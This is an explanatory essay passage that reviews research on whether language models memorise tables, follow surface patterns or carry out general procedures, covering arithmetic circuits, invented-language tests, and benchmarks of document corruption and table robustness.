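The other reading is that choosing and using tools well is itself the skill in question. Clients pay an accountant to know what to add up and to notice when the answer is absurd, so it doesn't matter to them that a spreadsheet does the arithmetic. Anthropic describes a similar case, summarised by The Rundown AI, in which Claude diagnosed a fault in a data pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair and then asked an engineer whether to put it into use. The tests came from ordinary software, but that software didn't choose what to test or when to consult a person.

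I don't expect one of these readings to be right for every task, but a fairly simple experiment could show which one fits a given task. A tester would keep the tools but replace the model with a script that always filters by the exact region name and adds up the column. On the tidy four-row table, the script gives the correct total of 200, so a language model needs nothing deeper than a stock line of code to succeed there. On the file with "north" and "200 est.", the script finds only the January row and reports 120. The tester could then create 1,000 files, each damaged in a different way, and compare the script's score with the model's. Both use the same interpreter, so any lead the model has must come from the model itself, and anyone who makes the surface-pattern claim has to explain that lead.

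## Whether models recall answers or apply general procedures

A model that beats a fixed script on 1,000 damaged files must be doing something the script doesn't, but its score doesn't show what. It might recognise files like those in its training data, follow cues that happen to match the right answer, or work out each total by a general procedure. Whether the surface-pattern claim holds depends on which of these it does. Researchers have tested this by asking models questions that recall can't answer and by tracing how a network arrives at an output.

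### Tables that models know by heart

In *Elephants Never Forget*, Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024) made the first careful study of memorised tables. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI's leading models of 2023, parts of well-known data files and asked for missing text. In one test, the model had to continue a file word for word from its opening rows. In another, it was given several rows from a random place in the file and had to produce the next one. In others, it had to fill in one unusual value hidden from a row, such as a name, or give only the first token of the following row.

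These tests work because real data contains chance variation that nobody can deduce. Suppose a column has 1,000 equally likely values. A model that wasn't trained on the file would fill in ten hidden values correctly about once in 10³⁰ attempts, so a model that does it was trained on the file. Failure proves much less, since a model may have stored a table that these prompts don't retrieve.

GPT-4 could write out all of Iris, a table of flower measurements that many tutorials use. Both models in the study had memorised the opening rows of all six popular tables and could reproduce random rows from four. They showed no sign of having memorised five tables that were not freely available online before 2022. So the claim that models copy is true of some famous tables.

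To measure how much this memory helps, Bordt and colleagues gave the models 20 rows with answers and asked them to predict the answer for another. GPT-4 was 96% accurate at predicting which passengers on the *Titanic* survived. When the researchers disguised the names and changed digits that had no bearing on survival, its accuracy fell to 82%. Rewording the column names and rounding the numbers lowered it to 80%, about the same as logistic regression, a standard statistical method, at 79%. On a newer table about incomes, the same changes barely affected GPT-4, which scored 78%, 78% and 77%. Most of its lead over logistic regression on the *Titanic* data therefore came from recognising the passengers.

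Share prices are an even clearer example. Given the values for the previous 20 days, GPT-4 predicted the next day's NASDAQ index with a typical error of 0.07% for 2020, which was in its training data, and 1.30% for 2022, which was not. Repeating the previous day's value would have had an error of 1.20% in 2022, so a test on 2020 alone would have made GPT-4 seem much better at forecasting than it was.

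The results on new tables are harder to classify. When Bordt and colleagues replaced the column names with X1, X2 and so on, and rescaled the numbers, GPT-4's accuracy at predicting incomes dropped from 77% to 57%. It had presumably been using general knowledge about who earns more, and could no longer tell which column was which. Using such knowledge is neither recalling a row nor applying a general procedure for learning from examples. On artificial data with no familiar meaning, both models did about as well as logistic regression with two columns, but fell behind as the number of columns grew.

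GPT-3.5 could also generate plausible rows for a table of Californian house prices when given only the table's name and column headings. The rows were not copies, but the columns varied together much as they do in the real table. Evidently, a system can learn a dataset's statistical patterns without storing every row or computing anything from a rule, which is the kind of ability the surface-pattern claim describes.

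Predicting survival is a different task from adding up sales, though. A passenger's row doesn't determine whether the passenger lived, so background knowledge is bound to matter. North's total can be calculated from the North rows alone, so a model that relies on what such tables usually contain has used the wrong method.

### Changing the rules

Even when test questions are kept out of the training data, a model may answer them by using surface patterns from similar questions it was trained on. Some researchers therefore change the rules of a familiar task. In base-ten arithmetic, 36 + 57 = 93. In base nine, where the digits stop at 8 and "10" means nine, 36 + 57 = 104. Carrying works the same way, except that a column overflows at nine instead of ten, so recalling the familiar answer gives the wrong result.

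In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu and colleagues paired standard tasks with altered versions, such as arithmetic in unusual bases. They tested models including GPT-4, Claude and PaLM-2 on 11 altered tasks, according to *A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023). They also checked whether the models understood the altered conditions. For base nine, one could ask what number comes after 8.

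The models did substantially worse under the altered rules, even when they usually passed the comprehension check. In most cases they still did better than chance. Wu and colleagues concluded that the models had some of the ability being tested, but that part of their success under the familiar rules came from procedures specific to those rules.

A low score on the altered version doesn't prove that a model is reciting answers. A calculator that works only in base ten will get every carry wrong in base nine, but its procedure for adding is sound. Most people would also be slower and less accurate in base nine. The drop in scores shows that the models' methods were narrow, but a narrow method can still be general within its range. These models are also three years old, so their scores are of historical interest.

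Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) took the idea further in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* by inventing languages. They described each language in English, without examples, and asked models to write in it or translate into it. They designed the rules so that a correct answer would look nothing like ordinary text. They set out to refute the claim that token co-occurrence, surface syntax and similar patterns explain what models do, which is close to the surface-pattern claim.

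The study tested GPT-4o, OLMo, Llama and Qwen. It counted Qwen with and without a written chain of thought as two models, for a total of five. Each model produced 50 outputs per rule, and most rules came in three wordings.

The simplest test used pairs of letters that are rare in English. One prompt presented the pairs as the building blocks of a new language and requested a story in that language. A second prompt included the same list but asked for an ordinary English story, and a third asked for an English story without showing the list. If models merely echoed their prompts, the two prompts with the list would have had similar effects. For GPT-4o, rare pairs made up about 57% of the letter pairs in the median story in the new language, 0.2% in the median English story written with the list in the prompt, and none in the one written without it. This is good evidence against simple echoing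 but weaker evidence against the broad surface-pattern claim, since a model could have learned from many texts that people who describe a code and ask for a message in it want the message written in the code's symbols.

Another rule required an extra, irrelevant verb ending in *-qw* beside every main verb. When the instructions added that the extra verb should be unrelated to the main verb, all five models produced pairs that were less similar in meaning. The models could thus make the verbs less related on request, even though English verbs that occur close together usually have related meanings.

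The translation tasks are the most informative, because they have answer keys. In one, a text uses *-qw* for the past tense, *-jx* for the present and *-kz* for the future, and the model has to translate it into a system that uses *-jx* for the past, *-kz* for the present and *-qw* for the future. A model that carries the endings over unchanged turns every past event into a future one. The model has to satisfy about 15 such constraints together, including changes to word order. A harder task has about 17 constraints and uses mainly digits and punctuation, so a correct answer shares no characters with the prompt.

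On the easier task, all five models came closer to the answer key than random strings did, but even a garbled translation that kept some of the right endings would do that. On the harder task, Qwen with a chain of thought had a median similarity of 0.65 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, while GPT-4o had 0.06, and OLMo and Llama had 0. Qwen sometimes reproduced the answer key exactly. The symbols in the key don't tend to occur together in training data, so it is very hard to explain an exact match by co-occurrence.

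To check for contamination, Zimmerman and colleagues searched eight large training collections for 19 strings from their prompts and answers. They found only one of the strings, in unrelated contexts. They couldn't search the private training data of GPT-4o or Qwen. They also report that ChatGPT seemed to retain part of a rule weeks after an early trial.

They claim only that some models sometimes follow rules in a way that surface patterns can't explain, so one convincing success counts for more than many failures. They don't claim that models reason, let alone that they understand as people do. Their phrase "meaning-mediated" refers to the effect of an instruction's content on the output, so the result doesn't address Bender and Koller's demand for a link to the world.

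The study has other limits. It is the first half of a larger project with 14 rules, and the team cleaned the outputs itself, though most results held for the uncleaned text. All its models are much less capable than those of late 2026. The evidence is weakest for Llama, which is the only model not trained further after pre-training and the closest to the kind the 2021 paper discussed.

### Fifty unpublished calculations

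Theoretical physics provides new problems that were not deliberately made strange. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) contains 50 unpublished problems contributed by experts, each with an answer that is easy to check but hard to guess. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra, working in OpenAI's Codex harness with web search and the ability to run programs, solved 49. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46.

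Most of the experts wrote their problems by changing something in a calculation they had published. One problem adapts a result about black holes in a five-dimensional spacetime to four dimensions. An author of the original paper needed about a day to adjust the equations and solve them numerically. Two weaker models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, found the published formulas and used them without the changes that four dimensions require. This was close to pure copying, and it gave the wrong answer. GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 made the changes correctly.

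Opus 5.5 made a similar mistake on another problem. With web access, it took the starting values from a related paper, although the question gave different ones. Without web access, it got the values right, so having a good source evidently makes copying more likely.

Overall, losing the web made little difference. GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 each still solved 46 problems, although many of the problems depend on formulas from specialist papers. Chandra and colleagues infer that the models have memorised much of the physics literature. Solving the problems therefore took both recall and calculation. The models needed the formulas, as a physicist does, and also had to work out how the new problem differed from the old one.

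Some contributors had used AI tools to solve their own problems, so Chandra and colleagues can't rule out that answers leaked. In several cases, though, they first marked GPT-6 Astra wrong, and the experts then found errors in their own solutions and agreed with its answer. Leaks can't explain these results, because a model that had copied the official solution would have copied the error too.

The test rules out copying whole answers more firmly than copying methods. Chandra and colleagues call the problems "turn-the-crank" because they extend known results with known techniques. They ran each agent only once under each condition, and the agents could write programs for the numerical work. The result is strong evidence that the best systems can choose a known method and adapt it correctly, but it doesn't show how the network makes that choice.

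### Reading a network and changing it

As a network processes text, it computes a long list of numbers at each token position, layer by layer. Researchers can record all these numbers. They can also stop the computation partway, change some numbers and let it continue, which nobody can do so precisely with a brain.

A probe like those that recovered the Othello board can show that the recorded numbers contain some information, but not that the network uses it. *Through the Bottleneck* (2026), a study of how models handle word order, describes activation patching, which tests whether the network uses the information by moving recorded numbers from one run into another.

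To apply patching to the sales table, a researcher could run the model on the original table, where North's total is 200, and on a copy where North's January sales are 135 and its total is 215. The researcher would then repeat the first run, but replace the model's internal values at one position and layer with those from the second run. If the answer changes from 200 to 215, that place carries the January amount and the model uses it. If the answer doesn't change, the amount may be stored elsewhere or in several places.

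Single artificial neurons are hard to interpret because most respond to many unrelated things. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) therefore built a second network that approximates parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. The second network has 30 million features, most of them inactive at any moment, and many respond to something a person can name. *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper, describes how to draw a graph of which features influence which others in producing an output.

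Such a graph describes the substitute network, so it is a hypothesis about Claude. Lindsey and colleagues tested such hypotheses by strengthening or suppressing the relevant features in Claude itself. For example, when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered Austin, and the graph suggested that it had first identified Texas. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered Sacramento. They also found a more direct route from Dallas to Austin that worked alongside the two-step route.

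### One sum, two paths

Lindsey and colleagues traced how the model completes "36+59=". There are only 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, and a large network could easily store them all, so a correct answer is no evidence that the model adds. Examining the model's internal computation can settle whether it does.

They found no stored answer for the whole sum. Instead, the work divides into two paths:

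1. One path estimates the size of the result. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for "the sum is near 92".
2. The other path looks only at the last digits. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 lead to a feature for "the sum ends in 5".
3. The two results combine. Of the numbers that end in 5, the closest to 92 is 95.

The method works because numbers with the same last digit are at least ten apart. If the estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum, the true sum is the closest number with the right last digit. The estimate of 92 is 3 away from 95 and 7 away from 85, so it leads to the correct answer, 95. An estimate of 89 would have led to 85.

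The model has memorised the sums of single digits. People who add on paper have memorised them too, and Levesque's pamphlet contains a table of them.

When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got 95, it answered that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. This is the method taught in schools, but it doesn't match the computation they had traced, so asking a model how it works is a poor way to find out. They suggest that the model learned to explain sums from people's explanations and separately learned to do them. A critic could call the explanation parroting, with some justification, but that wouldn't show that the addition is parroting too.

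Most important for the surface-pattern claim, the feature for "6 plus 9" also becomes active in texts that don't present the calculation as a sum. In one, a table of business costs rises by about 9,000 a month and has reached 26,880, so the next entry should begin with 35. In another, a list of astronomical observations gives a period that starts at minute 6 and should last about 39 minutes. A third cites volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 belongs to 1995 (1959 plus 36).

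Lindsey and colleagues tested whether the model uses this feature to predict the year in the citation or simply remembers the year. When they replaced the feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, which ends in 8, as does the sum of 9 and 9.

A cost table and a citation differ completely in wording, position and format. Even the broad surface-pattern claim requires a mechanism to be tied to at least one of these, so a mechanism that does the same job in both doesn't fit the claim. But the model must also determine that addition is needed and which numbers to add, and Lindsey and colleagues leave how it does this for future work. A model with a sound procedure for adding could still start it because of a surface cue, such as the word "total" in a heading, and so sometimes correctly add numbers it shouldn't.

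### A bag of rules or a clock?

Nikankin and colleagues agree that language models don't store whole sums, but they give a different account of how models do arithmetic. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) argues that models use a "bag of heuristics". The team sorted neurons by the simple rule each seems to follow. One neuron, for example, favours results between 4 and 6. Many neurons each raise the scores of results that fit their own rule, and the model outputs the result with the highest score, so no single neuron works out the answer.

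Three made-up rules show how this could work for 36 + 59. The first adds a point to every result from 80 to 100, the second to every result that ends in 5, and the third to every result that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. No single rule is enough to identify the answer. But only 85 and 95 satisfy the first two, and 85 leaves a remainder of 1, so 95 is the only result with three points.

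Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent a number as a position on a helix, a shape like a coiled spring. The position along the spring corresponds to the number's size, and the position around it corresponds to repeating patterns such as the last digit. They propose that the models add using an algorithm that combines rotations, much as one adds hours on a clock.

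Take a dial that goes round once every 10 units. The number 36 is at 6/10 of a turn, or 216°, and 59 is at 9/10, or 324°. Together they make 540°, which is one full turn and 180°, so the hand points at 5. On a dial that goes round once every 100 units, 36 is at 129.6° and 59 at 212.4°. They add up to 342°, which is 95/100 of a turn. In symbols, a number n on a dial with period T has the angle

θ(n) = 2πn / T

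and the angles of a and b add up to the angle of a + b, apart from whole turns.

Using several dials helps because a network represents numbers imprecisely. On the dial with period 100, neighbouring numbers are 3.6° apart, so an error of 2° would give the wrong result. On the dial with period 10, they are 36° apart, so the same error would not change the result. The period-100 dial can then supply the approximate size and the period-10 dial the last digit. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* reports preliminary evidence that GPT-J, one of the models, would be much less accurate if it added along a straight line instead.

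Lindsey and colleagues also found "rough size plus last digit" in Claude. The two other accounts may be closer than their titles suggest, because a neuron that becomes active when the dial's hand is near 5 would look like a neuron with a rule about results ending in 5. Kantamneni and Tegmark show that changing the helix affects addition and subtraction, so the helix plays a part in the models' arithmetic. Their abstract presents the further claim that the models combine the helices by rotation as a proposal.

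Evidence from a much smaller network is harder to dispute. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained a network only to add six-digit numbers, for which there are about 10¹² possible sums. They worked out the algorithms it had learned, then copied the relevant parts into a larger network, which they trained mostly on subtraction. The larger network learned to subtract accurately and used the copied parts for both tasks. So a network of this type can learn an arithmetic procedure that researchers can identify and reuse, though this doesn't prove that a model trained on general text learns the same one.

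### Programs and tables inside the network

Most structured tasks take more than arithmetic; a programmer also has to keep track of what a program has done so far. Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, trained a small model on programs that move through a two-dimensional grid. The training text introduced each program with some examples of the grid before and after the program ran, but never showed the states in between.

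They then trained a probe to predict those hidden states from the model's internal activity. The probe became more accurate as the model's training went on, so the model had learned something about what each instruction does, although its only task was to predict the next token. Bender and Koller's Java example excluded sample inputs and outputs, but these programs came with both, so the experiment doesn't contradict their argument about form alone.

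The probe, rather than the model, might have learned to interpret the programs. Jin and Rinard tested this by giving the instructions different meanings, for example treating "turn left" as "turn right", and training a new probe to predict the resulting states. If the model had recorded only the text of the program, a probe should learn either set of meanings about equally well. The original meanings were easier to recover, which suggests that the model had done some of the interpreting. The test doesn't show how far the model's output depends on the states.

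Research on tables is newer and less conclusive. In *A Closer Look into LLMs for Table Understanding*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2026) tracked attention in 16 models on 2,000 questions about tables. Attention is the mechanism by which a network brings information from one position in the text to another. In the early layers, it spreads over the whole table. In the middle layers, it concentrates on a few cells, and the later layers use what those cells contain. When one model was asked which nation had won the most gold medals, attention in its middle layers concentrated on the cell "China" and the heading "Gold".

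When Wang and colleagues blocked attention to the table in the early layers of five models, accuracy fell by 44 to 65 points. This shows that the models were reading the table, but a model that always gave the last number would need to read it too. The link between attention and correct answers is more relevant. On 200 questions that required finding a cell, two models answered correctly 66% and 71% of the time when the right cell was among the 20 that received the most attention in the middle layers. Twenty cells is a generous cutoff for a small table, and the models still got about a third of these questions wrong, so attending to the right cell was not enough to produce the right answer.

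*From Table to Cell* (2026) is less favourable to the models. It compares attention in Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with the cells that people marked as relevant in 1,600 tables. The match was poor, and reordering the rows disturbed the match more than it did in models that read text in both directions. The two studies are compatible, since a model can often find a useful cell without following rows and columns the way a person does.

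*Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) offers causal evidence about how models keep track of which facts belong to which things in a text. It proposes that they hold these links in something like the cells of a grid. When the researchers patched attention heads, the separate units that carry out attention, one at a time, a fairly small set, mostly in the middle layers, strongly affected answers such as "Berlin". Disabling those heads in Llama 3 sharply reduced accuracy, while disabling random heads did much less damage. Selecting North's amounts from a table requires the same general kind of link, so a mechanism like this could perform that step. Nobody has yet traced the whole process in a current frontier model, from a user's question through the selection of rows to the total.

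### How much remains unexplained

Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try. They chose the published examples because the method worked on them, and even there it captures only a small part of what the model was doing. Their substitute network also leaves gaps, which they mark in the graphs but can't interpret. The trace of 36 + 59 is therefore good evidence about how the model does that sum and similar ones, but it doesn't show how common such clean mechanisms are.

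Some researchers have since lowered their ambitions. Neel Nanda leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies how networks work internally. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he describes how the team stopped trying to explain a network almost completely and turned to more practical work on the safety of today's models.

One newer approach is to translate a model's internal activity into words, which Anthropic has trained Claude to do for its own activity. Readable translations would make it much faster to search for mechanisms, but they could be wrong, as the schoolbook explanation of 36 + 59 was. Someone still has to change the activity and check whether the output changes as the translation implies.

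### Do many small rules make a procedure?

The claim that models copy their answers is wrong for much structured work. There was almost certainly nothing to copy for Qwen's exact translations or GPT-6 Astra's corrections to the physics answers. Models do copy some famous tables, so a score on public data needs a contamination check before it counts as evidence of anything other than copying.

The surface-pattern claim has to be judged separately for each task. For small sums, the evidence against it is strong, because Lindsey and colleagues found the same mechanism at work in very different texts and changed the result by altering that mechanism. For following unfamiliar instructions, exact translations count heavily against the claim, although most models did much worse on digits and punctuation, which shows how much they depended on familiar forms. For reading tables, the evidence is still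 too limited to rule the claim out.

A defender of the parrot view could reply that a set of small rules is just a larger collection of patterns. The strength of this reply depends on what the rules are about. A rule that makes a model favor the last number in a table depends on the layout and fails when someone moves a row, while a rule about remainders depends only on the numbers and works wherever they appear.

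Rules of that kind can be exact. Suppose a system can only add remainders after division by 7, by 11 and by 13. It needs three tables with 49 + 121 + 169 = 339 entries in all. Since 7 × 11 × 13 = 1,001, the three remainders together uniquely identify each whole number from 0 to 1,000, so the 339 entries give the right answer to all 501,501 sums with a result in that range. No single table performs ordinary addition, but the whole system does, and it would be odd to deny this just because its method has several parts.

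Such a system works only over a limited range. Asked for 500 + 501, it would answer 0, because 1,001 leaves no remainder after division by 7, 11 or 13. The rules in a real network are messier and probably fail more gradually, but a fixed set of them may also stop working on numbers much larger than those in training. By the definition of a general procedure, the system has one for adding whole numbers whose sum is at most 1,000, but not for adding whole numbers of any size.

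A chain of thought can remove this limit. If a model writes out a long sum one column at a time, it only needs to add single digits, carry and keep its place. When two numbers are added, no column comes to more than 9 + 9 + 1 = 19, however long the numbers are.

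## Where strong performance and strange failure occur together

A model that can add a column of any length, carrying digit by digit, may still change one of the amounts while copying the column into another file. In 2026, researchers documented this and other odd failures in models that did well on most tests of the time. Some of these mistakes are what we would expect from a parrot, but others look more like those of a competent person who didn't check their work.

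### A ledger that comes back changed

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, studied what happens when people have a model make a long series of edits to a document without checking each one. Their test, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 fields, including accounting, Python programming, crystallography and music notation. It has 310 sets of real documents, most with five to ten editing tasks.

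To grade an edit, a tester normally needs a correct version to compare it with. Laban and colleagues avoided this need by pairing every edit with its inverse. One of their documents is the ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit. The model splits the ledger into a separate file for each category of expense. Then, in a new session with no memory of the first, it merges the files back into one ledger, ordered by date. If it makes no mistakes, the final ledger has the same content as the original.

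Suppose the ledger had only three entries:

| Date | Item | Category | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | Pizza | Food | 84 |
| 5 March | Train tickets | Travel | 120 |
| 9 March | Sandwiches | Food | 48 |

The food file should contain 84 and 48. If the model writes 84 twice, the merged ledger will have the right items in the right order, but its total will be 288 instead of 252. Nothing looks wrong, and in the second session the model can't tell that the sandwiches cost 48.

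A program scores the result from 0 to 100 by extracting the content of both versions and comparing it. For a recipe, changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score, but rewriting 200 g as 0.2 kg doesn't.

This measures whether content survives, not whether the model did the job well. If the model put the train tickets in the food file but left the entry unchanged, merging by date would return the entry to its place and hide the mistake. A model that made no edits would get full marks, so Laban and colleagues checked that the models attempted the tasks.

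Each of 19 models went through ten round trips in a row, or 20 interactions. The models also received some related documents that the task didn't require, as often happens in an office.

| Model | Score after 2 interactions | Score after 20 interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 73.1 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 14.7 |

The three strongest models lost about a quarter of the content on average, and all 19 together lost about half.

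### Sudden losses

GPT 5.4 lost 5.7 points on the first round trip. If it had kept losing the same proportion of its remaining score, it would have scored about 56 after ten round trips (100 × 0.943¹⁰). It scored 71.5, so after the first trip it lost a smaller proportion per trip, on average.

One possible reason is that some documents are much more fragile than others. Suppose two-thirds of them never lose anything, and the rest lose 17.1% of what remains on every round trip. The average score is again 94.3 after the first round trip, but after ten it is

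2/3 + 1/3 × 0.829¹⁰ ≈ 0.72

GPT 5.4's reported scores stay within about a point of this made-up curve for all ten round trips. The curve can't fully explain the scores, because it never falls below 67, and GPT 5.4 dropped to 58.7 when Laban and colleagues extended the test to 100 interactions. But it shows how an average can hide large differences between documents.

Individual runs were very uneven. Models often completed a round trip almost perfectly, then lost 10 to 30 points or more in a single one. These large drops account for about 80% of the total damage. Within 20 interactions, 55% of GPT 5.4's runs had at least one drop of 10 points or more, compared with 38% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Weaker models mostly left items out, while the strongest mostly kept the items but got their content wrong, which is harder for a reader to notice.

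Scores were lower on longer documents. After 20 interactions, GPT 5.4 scored 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9 on documents of about 10,000. Removing the unneeded documents raised its score in the main test from 71.5 to 77.8. Tasks that reorganised a whole document, such as splitting and merging, were harder than local changes.

Python was the exception, with 17 of the 19 models scoring at least 98 after 20 interactions. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro reached that level in only 11 of the 52 fields. This unevenness, like that of OpenAI's agents across research tasks, makes it risky to judge a model on one kind of work by its results on another. Laban and colleagues point out that models tend to do best where a program can check the results. Explicit structure generally helped but wasn't enough by itself, since the models did worse on earnings statements.

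### Retyping instead of moving

Tools did not prevent this damage when Laban and colleagues gave four GPT models a basic harness that let them read files, write files and run code. After 20 interactions, the models scored about 6 points lower on average than without tools, and GPT 5.4 fell about 3 points to 68.3. This is surprising because a short program can move a ledger entry from one file to another without retyping the amount.

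They suggest two reasons. The tools made the models process two to five times as much input, and long inputs tend to reduce accuracy. The tasks also required some reading and judgement, so a simple program couldn't do the whole job, and the models often wrote out the new files rather than editing them with code. GPT 4.1 used code for only 10% of its edits and GPT 5.4 for 45%.

A careful bookkeeper would decide which category each payment belongs to, then cut and paste the entry. A model with a code interpreter can do the same by choosing the categories itself and using a program to move the lines. The models that rewrote whole files had this safer method available and didn't use it. This counts against them if choosing tools well is part of the skill we want to measure.

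Microsoft's follow-up to the study, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test for long series of edits with little human checking. It doesn't measure task completion, user satisfaction or a model's overall capability. The team also cautions against treating its simple harness as representative of commercial systems, which can check their own work and use software made for a particular field. They reject the conclusion that AI has no practical value at work.

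Microsoft sells AI for office work and has an interest in the milder reading, but the note is right about the scope of the test. Adding up the ledger before and after each edit would have caught the sandwich error. But someone has to build that check into the system, and many people who paste a document into a chat window don't have one.

The scores will also go out of date quickly. The final score rose from 14.7 for GPT 4o to 71.5 for GPT 5.4, which is only 16 months newer. The strongest models of late 2026 are newer than any of the 19, so these scores are a poor guide to how much damage the newer models would do.

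### Tables with something wrong in them

Laban and colleagues started with sound documents and watched them deteriorate, whereas *An Empirical Investigation of Robustness in Large Language Models under Tabular Distortions* (Dutta, Nigam and colleagues, 2026) starts with damaged ones. A scanner may read 57 as "S7", for example, or a PDF conversion may push a column down by one row. People can often see what has happened and work out what the table should say.

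The researchers took questions about tables from a public collection and used a program to damage the tables in nine ways. They wanted only cases where the damage affected how to work out the original answer but a reader could still recover it. A language model and then five human annotators rejected seven out of every eight candidates, leaving 506.

These are the results for two models that received each table as text and could also run Python:

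| Model | Clean tables | Damaged tables | Damaged tables, with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.55% | 78.85% | 84.46% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.99% | 65.02% | 74.11% |

The warning was a set of instructions on handling damaged tables. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 recovered nearly two-thirds of the accuracy it had lost, and GPT-5.4 recovered almost half. The instructions didn't contain the repaired values, so the models must already have been able to make many of these repairs. Without the warning, they tended to assume the table was sound or to throw out odd entries instead of repairing them.

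The exact size of the loss is less certain because the 506 damaged tables come from 316 clean ones, so some questions count several times. With the warning, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.46% on tables with damaged characters and labels, higher than its score on clean tables. The damage is very unlikely to have helped, so the two sets of questions probably differ in difficulty.

*Agentic Large Language Models* discusses a similar gap between knowing and doing in tests of whether models take other people's beliefs into account. It lists three possible explanations: the model lacks the ability, has it but doesn't use it unprompted, or has the right information internally but doesn't act on it. The effect of the warning suggests that, for most of the damaged tables, the model has the ability but doesn't use it unprompted.

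Columns that had slipped down were a different matter. This is how the sales table would look if the amounts moved down by one row:

| Region | Month | Sales |
|---|---|---|
| North | January | |
| South | January | 120 |
| North | February | 150 |
| South | February | 80 |
| | | 200 |

Adding the amounts next to "North" now gives 150. A careful reader would notice the gap at the top and the stray 200 at the bottom, move the column back up, and get the correct total of 200.

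Of the 61 questions of this kind, Claude Opus 4.6 answered 32 correctly without the warning and 35 with it. GPT-5.4 answered 22 correctly either way. When the damage had moved a row sideways instead, Claude Opus 4.6 answered all 56 questions correctly, with or without the warning.

The difference probably comes from where the error is visible. If North's February row moves one cell to the right, the word "February" appears under "Sales", and the row looks wrong by itself. If a column moves down, nearly every row looks normal, and the problem shows only at the ends of the table. A Python program that selects the North rows would return 150 without an error message.

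Dutta and colleagues also trained two small models to inspect a table before using it. One of them, Gemma-3-4B, improved from 30% to 39% accuracy on damaged tables, and it improved on clean tables too. So training can teach a model to check its data, though the results varied a lot across kinds of damage and training runs.

### The same table in another order

Reordering the rows or columns of most tables doesn't change their meaning, as long as each heading stays with its column. The sales table's four rows can be ordered in 24 ways and its three columns in six, so there are 144 ways to write the table, and North's total is 200 in all of them.

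A language model, however, receives the table as a single sequence: Region, Month, Sales, North, January, 120, South, January, 150 and so on. Here 120 is right next to "South", although it belongs to North. The network has to work out the rows and columns from the separators and each token's position. Since people usually put names first and totals last, it may also have learned to use that order as a clue.

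Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Order*, measured how much the order matters. They removed questions that depend on it, such as those about the first row. Another model, Gemini 2.5, compared each answer with the correct one and gave it a score from 0 to 1. These scores agreed well with human ratings. On one of the three sets of questions, which comes from the same collection that Dutta and colleagues used, the results were:

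| Model | Original order | One random order | Worst of 20 random orders | Worst order found by gradient search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.65 | not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.61 | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.22 |

The scores for one random order are the best guide to what would happen if someone shuffled a table without trying to make the model fail. GPT-4o kept about four-fifths of its original score, with drops ranging from 0.04 on one set of questions to 0.28 on another.

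The worst of 20 orders is a much harsher test. If a model fails on 5% of layouts, independently of one another, it has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of failing on at least one of 20, even though it answers correctly 95% of the time. These scores show that bad layouts exist, but they greatly exaggerate how often a user would come across one.

The gradient search deliberately looks for a bad layout. Trying every order is impractical for larger tables, since a table with eight rows and eight columns of data has about 1.6 billion possible orders. Instead, the search looks for the order that gives the correct answer the largest penalty, using the same penalty as in pre-training.

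A small change can't turn one row order into another, so the search first lets each position hold a mixture of rows. The first position might be 70% the North row and 30% the South row, with each row's shares adding up to 100% across all positions. The program can then calculate which small changes to the shares would make the correct answer less likely. An extra term in the calculation pushes the shares towards 0% or 100%, and the program finally picks the nearest real order. This requires access to the network's weights, so Dong and colleagues couldn't do it with GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5.

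One such order changed Llama-3.1-8B's answer to a question about which sports competition had the largest average attendance. With the table in its original order, the model correctly chose the State of Origin series, with 62,202. After the reordering, it started copying out the table, changed "Rugby Championship" to "Rugger Championship", put full stops into the numbers and finally gave the maximum attendance as 62. The model's attention to the cell with the right competition had fallen by more than three-quarters.

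Reordering the columns generally did more harm than reordering the rows. Dong and colleagues suggest this is because moving a column changes the sequence inside every row, while moving a row leaves the sequence inside it intact.

Some of the losses may have other causes. The largest ones for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 were on questions about financial reports, where a row such as "of which abroad" makes sense only below the row it refers to. Filtering out questions that contain words like "first" and "last" wouldn't remove such tables. Many of the other tables come from Wikipedia, and a model that remembers one from training may find it harder to recognise after a shuffle. The models also had to read each table as text, whereas a program that selects columns by name would get the same total in all 144 layouts.

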